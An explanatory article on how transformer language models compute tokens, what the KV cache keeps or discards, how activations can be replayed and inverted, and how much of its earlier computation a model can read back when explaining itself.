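# Whether interpretability tools can recover reasoning that a language model cannot report

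## How a language model computes one token

When a user asks a large language model, the kind of system behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, how it reached an answer, it produces an explanation. That explanation may or may not describe the computation that led to the answer. Interpretability researchers study what goes on inside trained neural networks and build tools that examine the computation directly, which raises the question of whether these tools can recover reasoning that the model cannot report.

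People often argue that only interpretability tools can recover reasoning that a language model cannot report. They say that a model discards its internal numbers after each word, so the only possible record of its reasoning is one that an outside tool makes while the model runs. Whether this argument works depends on which numbers the network computes for a single word, where it stores them, and which of them later steps can access.

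### From text to vectors

The standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that assigns a probability to every possible next word, given the words so far. A large language model does this with a neural network containing billions of numbers called parameters. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion. Training adjusts the parameters, which then stay fixed while people use the model. The numbers that the network computes from a particular text are called activations, and they vary with the input.

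Before a language model processes a prompt such as "The capital of France is", software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Most common English words take one token each, often including the neighbouring space, so this prompt is probably five tokens long. Other languages can need more tokens per word. Jurafsky and Martin count 27 tokens in the twelve-word German title of one of Einstein's papers.

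The network first looks up five rows in a table that holds one row of numbers for each token in its vocabulary. Each row is called an embedding. An embedding is a vector, which is an ordered list of numbers that can also be pictured as an arrow in a space with one dimension per entry. In the original transformer, the 2017 network design behind today's chat assistants, the list had 512 entries. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives a range from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. The embedding of "France" is the same in every sentence, so the network has to compute anything specific to this sentence in later steps. It handles word order separately, either by adding a position vector to each embedding or through the attention step described below.

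### What a layer does

From this point each of the five positions has a running vector of its own, the residual stream. The network is a stack of layers, anywhere from 12 to 96 or more, and every layer makes two additions to the vector at each position. If *h* is the vector as it enters a layer, then

*h′* = *h* + attention(*h* and the vectors at earlier positions)

*h″* = *h′* + feed-forward(*h′*)

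and *h″* goes on to the next layer. (Each step also rescales its input, a detail that matters little here.) Written out over the whole stack, the vector at any depth equals the original embedding plus everything that the layers so far have added. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, call this view central to the field, because it lets researchers split a computation into contributions from separate components. It also means that what an early layer writes stays available to late ones. As Elhage and colleagues point out, information persists in the stream until some later layer removes it by adding its negative, and they saw hints that some components do roughly that.

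The vector at "is" initially contains nothing about France. Attention adds that information. The layer multiplies the vector at each position by three fixed matrices to get three shorter vectors, called a query, a key and a value. To update "is", it compares the query at "is" with the key at every position up to and including its own. Each comparison is a dot product (the sum of the entry-by-entry products), divided by the square root of the number of entries in the key to keep the scores in a manageable range. The softmax function turns these scores into weights that sum to one, and the layer uses those weights to average the values.

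Suppose the scores for "The", "capital", "of", "France" and "is" are 0, 2, 0, 3 and 1. Softmax raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total, which gives weights of about 0.03, 0.23, 0.03, 0.62 and 0.08. The average consists mostly of the value from "France", with a fair amount from "capital". Another matrix brings this average back to full length, and the layer adds it to the residual stream at "is". A set of matrices that does all this is called an attention head. A layer runs many heads in parallel (eight in the original transformer), so one head might copy information about the country while another copies the information that the next word should be a capital.

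Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft of the textbook, stress that attention is the only component that takes in information from other positions. Attention also works in only one direction, so the vector at "France" can draw on "The capital of" but not on "is", which comes later. Inside the network, information therefore passes from earlier positions to later ones only through keys and values, which software usually stores in the KV cache.

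The feed-forward step processes each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix to get a longer list (2,048 entries from 512, in the original transformer), sets the negative entries to zero, and multiplies by another matrix to return to the original length. The entries of the longer list are called neurons. Current models use variants of this step and of attention, but they keep the same broad pattern. Barez and colleagues describe a rough division of labour in which attention moves and combines information across positions, while feed-forward steps transform it and often supply stored facts. In the example, attention would carry information about "France" and "capital" to the last position, and feed-forward steps would add something that favours "Paris". This is only a sketch. Experiments are needed to find which components produce the answer in a given model, and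 many may contribute.

### Scores, sampling and the loop

After the last layer, the network multiplies the vector at the final position, the one for "is", by the unembedding matrix. This gives one score for each token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. "Paris" should get a high probability, and tokens such as "a" and "located" will get some as well. The forward pass, which is one run through all the layers, ends with these probabilities.

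After the network computes the probabilities, a separate procedure picks the token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, which tends to make the text dull and repetitive. Most systems instead sample a token at random, in proportion to its probability. A setting called temperature divides every score before softmax, and a higher temperature spreads the probability more evenly across tokens. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with the prompt "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words.

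| Next word | Score | Temperature 0.1 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1.2 | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| the | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| your | 0.1 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| that | −0.5 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.23 |

At temperature 1, the word "your" comes up about 15 times in 100. The network computes that probability, but a random number generated outside the model determines which word comes up each time, such as "your" rather than "all". The network's computation can therefore only partly explain why a particular word was chosen.

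Suppose the software draws "Paris". It appends that token to the prompt, and the model computes new probabilities for whatever follows "The capital of France is Paris", perhaps a full stop. The software draws and appends the next token in the same way, and the process repeats until a special token marks the end. Each round adds only the chosen token to the visible text, so a "Paris" that had probability 0.99 looks the same as one that had probability 0.4.

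The same loop lets a model write out its working, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Given (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, a model might write that 4 plus 17 is 21 and that twice 21 is 42, and then give 49. Those intermediate numbers are ordinary output tokens produced by sampling, so a user can read them and later tokens can draw on them. Activations are separate from this text, and nothing in the procedure guarantees that the written steps match the computation that produced them. A model also doesn't always need to write the steps. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Anthropic researchers gave Claude Opus 4.5 the same sum with no room for working. It answered 49, and their readings of the residual stream showed 21, then 42, then 49 rising to the top at successively later layers.

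### Concepts as directions

Finding "21" in a list of several thousand numbers requires some idea of how the model represents it. Many neurons respond strongly to several seemingly unrelated concepts, so we can't assume that each concept has its own neuron. There is also no particular reason to expect a single entry of the residual stream to represent a concept. Elhage and colleagues observe that one could rotate the whole space, and adjust every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, without changing the model's behaviour.

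Researchers therefore look for directions. The linear representation hypothesis, as Barez and colleagues state it, holds that a concept can correspond to a fixed direction *φ* in the space of activations. The dot product of *φ* with an activation *h* then measures roughly how strongly the concept is present, and adding a multiple of *φ* to *h* pushes the model's behaviour towards the concept. A direction of this kind is the usual example of a feature, the field's word for whatever structure inside a model corresponds to a concept. On the strong form of the hypothesis an activation is approximately a weighted sum of such directions:

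*h* ≈ *a*₁*φ*₁ + *a*₂*φ*₂ + *a*₃*φ*₃ + …

The vector at "is" might contain a lot of "France", a fair amount of "capital city", some "the next word is a name" and a little "written in English", all in the same list of numbers.

A space of 5,000 dimensions has room for at most 5,000 directions that are all at right angles to one another, but it has room for vastly more that are nearly at right angles. A model can use these extra directions to represent more concepts than it has dimensions, though the concepts then interfere with one another slightly. For example, if the unit-length directions for "France" and another concept have a dot product of 0.1, then 3 units of "France" will show up as 0.3 units of the other concept even when that concept is absent. A network can tolerate errors of that size while few concepts are active at a time. This packing is known as superposition. *How Many Features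 Can a Language Model Store* (2026) gives a mathematical treatment in which the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, even if the next layer must be able to read them by simple linear operations. The result shows what is possible, but the widely held view that trained models do this on a large scale is still a hypothesis.

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) separates a strong version of the hypothesis, in which every feature is a direction, from a weak version, in which some are. The strong version seems false, since language models represent the days of the week in a circle. The weak version has plenty of support, but evidence that one concept has a direction is not evidence that another does. The case against single neurons may also be overstated. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues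 (2026) found that feed-forward neurons describe a model's computation about as sparsely as the features of sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for learning directions from data. Even when a direction works, the model may also encode the same concept in other layers or in some other form.

### Reading an activation and changing one

An outside tool can read an activation by copying the vector at some layer and position while the model runs, then calculating something from the copy, which leaves the run itself unchanged. The calculation may involve taking a dot product with a known direction or running a small classifier (a probe) trained to detect one property.

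The method of reading a middle layer's vector that takes the least compute is to skip the remaining layers and apply the unembedding matrix to it directly. *J-Space* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, demonstrates this on Gemma 3-4B, a small open model from Google with 34 layers. The prompt breaks off after the words "the animal that spins webs has". Around layer 15, the top candidates are fillers such as "been" and "not". After layer 26, "spider" and "legs" appear, and "eight" follows at layer 29. The word "spider" is not in the prompt, and the natural completion does not need it.

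The reading alone cannot establish that the model inferred "spider" and then looked up how many legs a spider has. A network may carry information that does not affect its answer, and a reader who already expects "spider" will be quick to see it in a list of candidates.

The other operation addresses this by changing an activation and letting the rest of the forward pass run. An intervention can add a multiple of a direction, remove the direction, or exchange it for another. In the Anthropic work, Claude received the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The researchers identified directions for "spider" and "ant" in the middle layers and swapped the amounts of the two, leaving the rest of each vector unchanged. The top answer went from 8 to 6, which shows that what they swapped affected the answer and was not just a by-product of the computation. Over 50 two-step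 prompts like this, swapping the unspoken middle term for a random alternative produced the matching new answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

The team ran a similar test on the capital of France. Replacing the internal direction for France with the one for China made the model answer as if the question had been about China, and the same swap also redirected questions about the country's language and continent. This suggests that several lookups use one shared representation of the country. The results were less consistent across a wider set of 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words. The expected answer ranked first in 76 trials, and in 101 when the swap was twice as strong. The swap worked best for countries and poorly for number words.

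Failures like these are hard to interpret. The researchers suggest two explanations for the number-word result. The model may process small integers by a route that the swap does not affect, or it may represent them along different directions from the ones the tool assigned to the number words.

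## What is discarded after each token, what is stored and what can be recomputed

Of the numbers a forward pass produces, the software keeps only the small part it needs to continue generating text. Once it has sampled "Paris" to follow "The capital of France is", it reuses the memory that held the rest.

### What the software keeps

Later tokens draw on earlier positions only through keys and values, so the software has to keep only those. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so adding "Paris" cannot change any vector at "France" or "is", and their keys and values stay valid as the text continues. In the usual arrangement, described in *InfoFlow KV* (2026), the software processes the whole prompt in a single pass, stores the keys and values for every token at every layer, and then adds a new set for each generated token.

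The table below lists what Gemma 3-4B computes for one token. The dimensions come from *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (Qasim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which argues that the KV cache is redundant. In the feed-forward row, the lists are assumed to be four times as long as the residual vector, as in the original transformer.

| Quantity | Numbers per token | What the software does with them |
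|---|---|---|
| Residual vectors entering the 34 layers | 87,040 | Frees them |
| Queries | 69,632 | Frees them |
| Attention weights | Up to 272 per token looked at | Frees them, or never holds the full set |
| Keys and values | 69,632 | Keeps them in the KV cache |
| Feed-forward activations | 348,160 | Frees them |
| Scores over the vocabulary | About 262,000 | Frees them after the draw |
| The chosen token | 1 | Keeps it as text |

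At two bytes per number, keeping everything except the attention weights would take about 1.7 MB per token, twelve times as much as the keys and values alone. The attention weights would eventually take even more, since each new token needs a weight for every earlier token. Tomar, Hooper and colleagues (2025) point out in *XQuant* that the key-value cache is already the main memory bottleneck when a server handles long texts in large batches, because the hardware must reload all of it for every new token. Operators therefore have good reason to discard anything that later tokens will not use. During training, however, the software needs many of the other activations to work out how to adjust the parameters. A researcher can also save any of them during ordinary use.

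The cache does not store what the last layer adds to the vector. Each layer computes its keys and values from the vector that enters it, so what the last layer adds at "is" affects only the scores for the next token. Once the model has drawn "Paris" from those scores, that word is all that remains of what the last layer added.

### How much the cache holds

For each token, Gemma 3-4B stores a key and a value in each of 34 layers, for four heads, with 256 numbers in each vector and two bytes per number:

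2 × 34 × 4 × 256 × 2 = 139,264 bytes

or about 136 KB. The model has eight query heads per layer but only four sets of keys and values, each of which serves two heads. This design, grouped-query attention, is a common way to shrink the cache.

Each layer thus stores 2,048 numbers computed from a residual vector of 2,560. Apart from rescaling and a rotation of the keys that encodes position, the layer computes them by multiplying the vector by fixed matrices. Because the result has fewer dimensions than the vector, many different vectors give the same result, so a layer's cache entry keeps only part of the information in the residual vector. A direction that a tool can read in the residual stream at layer 20 may be missing from that layer's keys and values, although those of another layer may preserve it.

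Picking one of about 262,000 tokens conveys at most log₂(262,000), or about 18 bits, while the cache entry takes up 1.1 million bits. If "Paris" has probability 0.99, drawing it conveys only about 0.01 bits to someone who already knows the probabilities.

The cache takes up 60,000 times as much storage as the text, but it adds no information for someone who has the weights and can do the computation. The weights, the earlier tokens and the new token together determine every number in the new token's cache entry. The cache stores results that have already been computed, in a form the network can use directly when processing later tokens. How much of these results the model can consult to describe its own reasoning is a separate question.

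### Windows, eviction and compaction

The figure of 136 KB applies to recent tokens. In 29 of Gemma 3-4B's 34 layers, attention covers only a sliding window of the latest tokens, so the software can drop a token's keys and values from those layers once the window has moved past it. Attention in the other five layers covers the whole text, so an old token still takes up 5 × 4,096 bytes, or 20 KB. A text of 100,000 tokens therefore needs roughly 2 GB instead of 14 GB.

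Other systems save memory by eviction, deleting entries that some rule marks as unimportant. This can change the output a great deal. Qasim and colleagues tried five eviction methods on two small Qwen models with a context of 512 tokens. Even when the methods kept 384 tokens, the models' next 50 tokens matched the full-cache output at only 6% to 28% of positions. This is a strict measure, since one early difference can change every token after it, but the probabilities also changed substantially.

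Compacting the cache alters the entries that remain. The method in *The KV-Surgeon* (2026) deletes entries separately for each attention head, then adjusts the remaining values so that the head's output stays close to the original. The compacted cache therefore contains numbers that the network never computed when it read the text.

A cache usually doesn't last long. A server may drop it when memory runs short and rebuild it from the text if the conversation resumes. A cache can also be saved, and *KV-LTM* (2026) proposes keeping each session's cache as long-term memory for a personal assistant. A saved cache can be reused exactly only if its tokens form the unmodified beginning of the new text. Methods that splice or reorder saved segments only approximate what a fresh run would compute.

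### Running the text again

The activations that the software discards can be recomputed later, because they are a fixed function of the weights and the tokens. The only random step is sampling each token, and the transcript records the result. Anyone who has the weights and the full transcript can run the text through the network again and obtain the residual vectors, queries, attention weights and all other activations. An interpretability tool can therefore make a record of a model's reasoning after the model has run.

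Qasim and colleagues tested this on six models with between 135 million and 4 billion parameters. In one experiment, they captured the residual vectors entering each layer, recomputed the keys and values from them, and compared the results with the cache. The two matched exactly in every layer with full attention. They also generated 30 tokens with the cache, and 30 without it by rerunning the model on the entire text for each new token. The outputs were identical for all six models, but generating without the cache took 1.7 to 3.8 times as long.

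The zero difference is nearly true by definition, since the experiment applied the same operations to the same numbers in the same order. Comparing the generated text is a better test, but it used only one prompt, about why the sky is blue. In Gemma's sliding-window layers, however, the recomputed values matched but the keys did not. When the researchers ran the model entirely by recomputation, its score on HellaSwag, a four-way multiple-choice test, fell from 49.2% to 25.0%, which is chance. They attribute this to their method, which left out the windows and the way these layers encode position, both of which a faithful rerun has to reproduce.

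The paper also incorrectly claims that one residual vector per token, 5 KB in Gemma, can replace the whole 136 KB entry because a single vector "serves all L layers". The keys and values at layer 20 come from the vector that enters layer 20. To compute that vector from the one that enters layer 1, the software has to run layers 1 to 19, and attention in each of them also needs the vectors at all earlier positions. One stored vector per token is therefore enough only if the software reruns the network from that vector at every position. If the stored vector is the one that enters layer 1, storing it is unnecessary, because the software can look up the embedding from the token.

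Rebuilding each layer's keys and values without rerunning the model requires storing the vector that enters each layer, as the paper's own pseudocode does. For Gemma 3-4B this takes 34 × 5,120 = 174,080 bytes per token, a quarter more than the cache it would replace. Tomar and colleagues ran into the same problem. Storing layer inputs halves the memory for older models, in which the key and the value are each as long as the residual vector. For Llama 3.1 8B it would double the memory, because each layer computes only 2,048 numbers of keys and values from a vector of 4,096. The mistake undermines the claimed 27-fold saving, but the weights and the text are still enough to recompute the keys and values.

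### Conditions for an exact rerun

*Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) formally defines deterministic inference. The definition fixes the weights, the number formats, and every aspect of the hardware and software that affects the values. Inference is then deterministic if any two runs with the same prompt and the same initial state of the random sampler produce bit-for-bit identical scores at every output position that both reach. Replaying a transcript doesn't require the sampler, because the transcript already contains the sampled tokens.

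Recomputing the activations requires the model's weights, so for a closed model only the developer and those it gives access can do it. It also requires the complete transcript, including any system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), any documents that the software inserted, and any chain of thought that the user never saw. Someone who had only the visible answer would run the network on a different text, and the activations would differ at every position after the first missing token.

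Arithmetic is a subtler problem. Computers round after each addition, so the order of a sum can affect the result. If a machine keeps three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. A forward pass contains a huge number of these sums, and the software splits them up differently depending on the hardware and workload.

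Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of the variation that users see to server load. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the batch's size affects the order in which numbers are added. The researchers asked Qwen3-235B, a large open model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 (greedy decoding) and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the researchers used software that adds in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical.

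Differences can grow much larger over a long chain of thought. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model in twelve set-ups that differed only in the type and number of processors and the batch size. In a common 16-bit format, the model's accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across set-ups, and the length of its answers varied by about 9,000 tokens. Both variations disappeared in 32-bit arithmetic.

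Those experiments generated new text each time, so one changed token could change the rest of the answer. Replaying a transcript avoids this because the tokens are fixed, but the recomputed scores can still differ slightly. Qin and colleagues had models generate text, fed the same tokens back in, and compared the two sets of scores. With the default settings of vLLM, a widely used serving program, 53 of 384 comparisons matched exactly on Llama 3.1 8B and 5 of 384 on Gemma 3-4B. They also tested four configurations of vLLM and a rival program, SGLang, that were designed to be deterministic. Three of these matched every time on Llama, but on Gemma the best of them matched in 192 of 384 cases. The team's own system matched in all 384 on both models.

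Operators who plan ahead can now also make exact replay possible with little slowdown. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examines training software that recomputes the probabilities of tokens a model has just generated. Under standard settings, the software reproduced the original probability exactly for 1.0% to 47.7% of tokens. With the choice of calculation routines fixed in advance, it did so for every token, and generation took only about 3% longer per token. This method doesn't help with a past run on an ordinary server, where the exact bits depended on which other requests shared the batch.

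A count of exact matches doesn't show how large the mismatches are, since even a change in the last digit counts as one. *The Illusion of Equivalence* (Chodavarapu and Xu, 2026) gives some evidence of their size. It compares runs with and without a cache on three models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. About 1% of tokens changed in 16-bit arithmetic and none changed in 32-bit, which suggests that rounding was the cause. The paper also reports that the two methods diverged in all 31,500 pairs of longer runs, often from the first token. Rounding alone is unlikely to explain an effect that large, so the controlled comparison of 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic seems the better guide. A 1% rate is compatible with the perfect agreement that Qasim and colleagues saw, because if changes were independent, six runs of 30 tokens would all match about one time in six.

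For most interpretability work, an approximate rerun is probably good enough. Chodavarapu and Xu put the average rounding error in a single dot product at 0.036%. Errors can build up over layers, but one of that size would barely affect a reading along a concept's direction. Reruns are less reliable when two words are nearly tied. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, "know" led "have" by 50% to 44% in one set-up, while in another both were at about 47%, with "have" slightly ahead. A rerun might put the wrong word first there, but it would still show that the choice was close.

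*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) uses approximate agreement to check whether a provider ran a model correctly. The method recomputes the output with a trusted copy of the model and the same random seed, so tokens should rarely differ unless something has gone wrong. It also compresses activations into short fingerprints that can be checked against a later recomputation.

Eviction and compaction matter more than rounding. If the software deleted the cache entry for "France" before the model generated a later token, a rerun with the full cache would produce activations that did not occur in the original run. The person doing the rerun therefore needs to know what the software deleted or altered, and when, which few transcripts are likely to include.

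### From activations back to text

The text and the weights determine the activations. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove a converse in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*. In almost every standard transformer, the map from texts to final vectors at the last position is injective, meaning that two different texts never produce the same vector.

The theorem assumes a finite vocabulary and a maximum text length. The initial parameters must be drawn at random from a continuous distribution, and training must take a finite number of gradient-descent steps (small adjustments that reduce the model's error) with step sizes between 0 and 1. Every component must be real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness. The original transformer fails this condition because it sets negative entries to zero, but the smoother functions in current models meet it.

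The result follows from treating the squared distance between the final vectors of two different texts as a function of the parameters. This function is real-analytic, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set that a random draw has probability zero of landing in. It isn't zero everywhere, because some parameters separate the two texts, for example by making an attention head copy the first token on which the texts differ to the last position. Random initial parameters therefore give the two texts different final vectors with probability one. There are finitely many pairs of texts, so the same holds for all pairs at once. Gradient descent preserves this property because a step changes the distribution of possible parameters but cannot give any of these zero-probability sets a positive probability. Someone could still deliberately make two texts share a final vector by giving two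 tokens the same embedding.

The theorem applies to exact real numbers, but computers store numbers with limited precision. In Gemma 3-4B the final vector has 2,560 entries of 16 bits each, or 40,960 bits. At 18 bits per token, there are more possible texts of 2,276 tokens than possible vectors, so some of those texts must collide, meaning they share a vector. Most of those texts are gibberish, and texts that anyone would write may never collide. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions in about 5 billion pairs drawn from 100,000 real prompts on six models. They also took the ten prompts whose vectors were closest together, added every possible next token to each, and compared about 343 billion pairs per model, again without finding a collision. Storing the weights at 4-bit or 8-bit precision produced none either.

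They then turned the result into a method for recovering text, called SIPIT. It requires the model's weights and the vector at every position of one layer. The vector at the first position depends only on the first token, so the program tries candidate tokens until one reproduces that vector. It then finds each later token in the same way, using the tokens it has already recovered. Gradients guide the search, so it rarely tries many candidates. On GPT-2 Small, an old and small model, it recovered all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens exactly, in 28 seconds on average. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, ran the released code on 100 other prompts and also recovered all of them. Their own, slower method recovered 97.5% of ten-token prompts. Recovering a text efficiently from the last vector alone remains an open problem, even though that vector identifies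 the text in principle.

A company that stores these vectors is in effect storing its users' text. Nikolaou and colleagues argue, correctly, that missing information cannot explain a probe's failure to find some fact about the input. But the information can be present in a form that neither a simple probe nor the model's own later layers can use. A file's checksum, similarly, differs from that of almost any other file, but nobody can read the file's contents from it.

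## How much of its earlier computation a model can read back

An engineer with the weights and the full transcript can recompute nearly every activation from a past run, but the model itself cannot inspect those activations directly. When a user asks how it reached an answer, it generates the explanation token by token, and each token can draw only on the text so far and on the keys and values that its attention heads can reach.

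An outsider and the model can have access to different records of the model's computation. If a researcher copies residual vectors to disk, the model cannot use them unless someone puts them into its prompt. The model does use its KV cache at every step, though most users never see it. People who say that a model has "no record of its reasoning" often don't distinguish between records an outsider can read and records the model can use.

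### The argument that past states are gone forever

Set out in steps, the argument is this:

1. After each token, the software discards the activations that produced it.
2. Only the chosen token passes from one forward pass to the next.
3. A later self-report can draw only on what earlier passes handed on.
4. So a self-report can draw only on the text, and the model is in the same position as any other reader of the transcript.

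The software passes on more than the chosen token because it also keeps the keys and values. Without a cache, it would rebuild the same states from the text, so the effect would be the same. The third step is sound if "handed on" covers rebuilt states as well as stored ones, but the conclusion also depends on the second step, which fails.

A pseudonymous writer called eggsyntax once made this argument in public and then withdrew it. The researchers Comsa and Shanahan had proposed that a language model's self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process links that state to the report. In one of their case studies, a model wrote a poem and then described its creative process. In an aside, eggsyntax objected that such a report could never meet the definition, because the state that produced the poem was "gone forever" by the time the model described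 it, and only the words of the poem could offer clues.

A commenter replied that the definition requires only a causal chain, which can run through the traces a state leaves behind, as it does in human memory. The commenter added that the network recomputes the same states whenever it processes the same text. eggsyntax agreed and retracted the paragraph as false for real transformers that cache keys and values. An exception remains when a conversation exceeds the model's maximum context length, because the earliest tokens drop out and the states that the network computes without them may differ from the originals.

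The retraction was right, but it shows only that a causal route exists. The model in the poem example also reported reading the poem aloud several times, which it cannot have done. No stored key or value could make that report true.

Janus, another pseudonymous writer, has argued the positive case. Information in a transformer moves up through the layers in the residual stream, and it moves right, from earlier tokens to later ones, through keys and values. It can make these moves in any order. To travel *n* layers up and *m* tokens to the right, it can take any of

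C(*m* + *n*, *n*) = (*m* + *n*)! / (*m*! *n*!)

routes. Three layers up and two tokens along gives 10. For 34 layers up, the count passes 10⁸⁰, a common estimate of the number of atoms in the visible universe, at a distance of about 3,000 tokens. Janus concludes that anyone who says models cannot, in principle, introspect on what they computed at earlier tokens is simply wrong, and treats how far trained models use these routes as a separate question.

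That conclusion seems right, but the huge number of routes does little to support it. All the routes share the same limited set of vectors, so counting them doesn't measure how much information gets through, and a trained model may use very few of them. The routes also only go up or to the right, never down.

### What a later token can reach

Suppose a toy model with four layers receives the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". At the last position, "is", layer 1 combines "animal" and "webs", layer 2 produces "spider", layer 3 produces the number eight, and layer 4 favours the digit "8" over the word "eight". A real model would spread this work over many more layers. The software samples "8", and the user then asks which animal the model identified.

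Layer 2 is the first to add "spider" to the vector at "is". Each layer computes its keys and values from the vector that enters it, so the keys and values at "is" can't contain "spider" until layer 3. A later token reads them in its own layer 3, after its layers 1 and 2 have already run. The model then has only the rest of layer 3 and layer 4 to turn "spider" into an answer.

| What the model computes at "is" | Layer that computes it | First layer that can read it at a later token | What is left there to process it |
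|---|---|---|---|
| "animal" and "webs" together | 1 | 2 | Feed-forward step of layer 2, then layers 3 and 4 |
| "spider" | 2 | 3 | Feed-forward step of layer 3, then layer 4 |
| The number eight | 3 | 4 | Feed-forward step of layer 4 |
| Digit rather than word | 4 | None | Nothing, since only the token "8" passes on |

Let *h*(*ℓ*, *t*) be the residual vector at position *t* after layer *ℓ*. If the tokens stay fixed, changing *h*(*ℓ*, *t*) can affect *h*(*m*, *t′*) at a later position *t′* only if *m* > *ℓ*. Relaying the information through intermediate positions doesn't avoid this constraint, because each attention step writes its result one layer higher.

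Suppose "8" had a probability of 0.51 and "eight" had 0.48. When processing later tokens, the model cannot retrieve those probabilities, because the last layer's output is not stored in the cache. It might be able to estimate them from what lower layers had already computed, but it cannot recover the final comparison or the random number used to choose the token.

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Anthropic's researchers introduce the Jacobian lens, which lists the words that an activation disposes the model to say. To build it, they calculate how a tiny change to the vector at one layer and position shifts the last layer's vector at that position and at every later one, then average over a thousand prompts. The lens relies on the influence that past states have on later ones other than through the text. Without that influence, all the terms for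 later positions would be zero, but they are zero only for changes made after the last layer. The lens doesn't show how strong the influence is, however, since the researchers got similar results when they counted only effects on the current position.

Their readings also suggest that the layer limit may restrict the model less than it seems to. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, abstract concepts appear in the middle layers, and the readings switch to the next token in the final few layers. If other models share this pattern, much of what later tokens cannot reach concerns the choice of the next word, while a concept such as "spider" usually appears early enough to leave several layers where later tokens can read it. A model would then be better able to report what it was thinking about than how close it came to writing something else.

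The toy model could correctly reply "spider" without reading anything back, because the word "webs" is still in the text and the model can infer the spider again at later tokens. To test whether it had read the stored state at "is", an experimenter would have to change that state, leave the text alone, and see whether the reply changed.

### How much of each vector gets through

Janus also claims that the values pass forward with little reduction in dimension, so a later token could in principle read nearly everything in an earlier residual vector at the same layer. This is true of the original transformer, in which the eight heads' values together have as many dimensions as the residual vector.

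Many current models store much less. Half of what Gemma 3-4B caches in each layer consists of keys, which only help to set the attention weights. The content arrives through the values, which have 1,024 numbers, compared with 2,560 in the residual vector. The matrix that produces a layer's values must therefore send at least 2,560 − 1,024 = 1,536 independent directions to zero, and a concept that lay entirely within those directions could not reach any later token through that layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, the values are only a quarter as long as the residual vector. Janus's claim about a single layer is therefore wrong for models like these.

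The loss across all layers is probably smaller, because later layers may pass on what one layer's values miss. The values of the 14 layers above layer 20 contain 14,336 numbers in total, more than five times the length of the vector. Training also favors putting information that later tokens need where the values will pick it up. Gemma loses more information from distant tokens, because only five of its 34 layers attend beyond a sliding window. Information first computed at or above the last of those five layers cannot pass directly to a distant token.

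A second bottleneck limits what a later token can read. Each of Gemma's eight query heads per layer returns 256 numbers, a weighted average over earlier positions, so a new token receives 2,048 numbers per layer whether it follows ten tokens or 100,000. Averaging over many positions also blurs their contents together. A long explanation eases this somewhat, since each of its tokens can attend to different positions.

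What the attention heads fetch depends on training. Models learn to predict text and then to give answers that people or automated graders rate highly. Retrieving the fact that the topic is spiders helps with both tasks, but retrieving the internal steps that led to "8" would seldom help with either, so a model may leave that information unread even when its heads could reach it.

### When the text is gone as well

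Chat software often removes the chain of thought from earlier turns before it sends the model a new message. Suppose a model writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning and then recommends the cheaper of two boilers. When the user asks why, the software sends the original question, the recommendation and the new question, but not the reasoning. The software then normally recomputes the keys and values for the text that followed the removed reasoning, so the states at the recommendation are no longer the ones the model had when it wrote the recommendation.

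The common argument's conclusion, that the model has lost its earlier states, is true in this case, but only because someone deleted the text. The model has to infer plausible reasons from the question and the answer, much as another reader would, although it may guess well because it has the weights that produced the answer. An operator who kept the full transcript can still run the model on it again and examine any layer.

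If the software had kept the old cache entries for the recommendation, some traces of the reasoning would have survived, because the model attended to the reasoning when it wrote the recommendation. Replacing a long conversation with a summary has a similar effect to deleting reasoning. The model can access the summary and the states it computes while reading it, but not the states from the original conversation.

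Only the weights carry over into a new conversation. If the product has a memory feature, it usually supplies notes from earlier conversations as text, which the model reads as it would read anyone's notes. Restoring a saved cache would bring back more of the earlier computation.

### How many steps fit between written tokens

Because information never moves down through the layers during a forward pass, a model can do only a limited amount of sequential work before it has to write something. Suppose a text says that Ana reports to Ben, Ben to Cleo, Cleo to Dev, and so on. If the four-layer toy model looks up one manager per layer at its last position, it can follow four links in a forward pass. To go further, it can write the name it has reached. The software feeds that name back in at the bottom, and the next pass can follow four more links from there. After writing ten names, the model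 could reach the 44th link on its eleventh pass.

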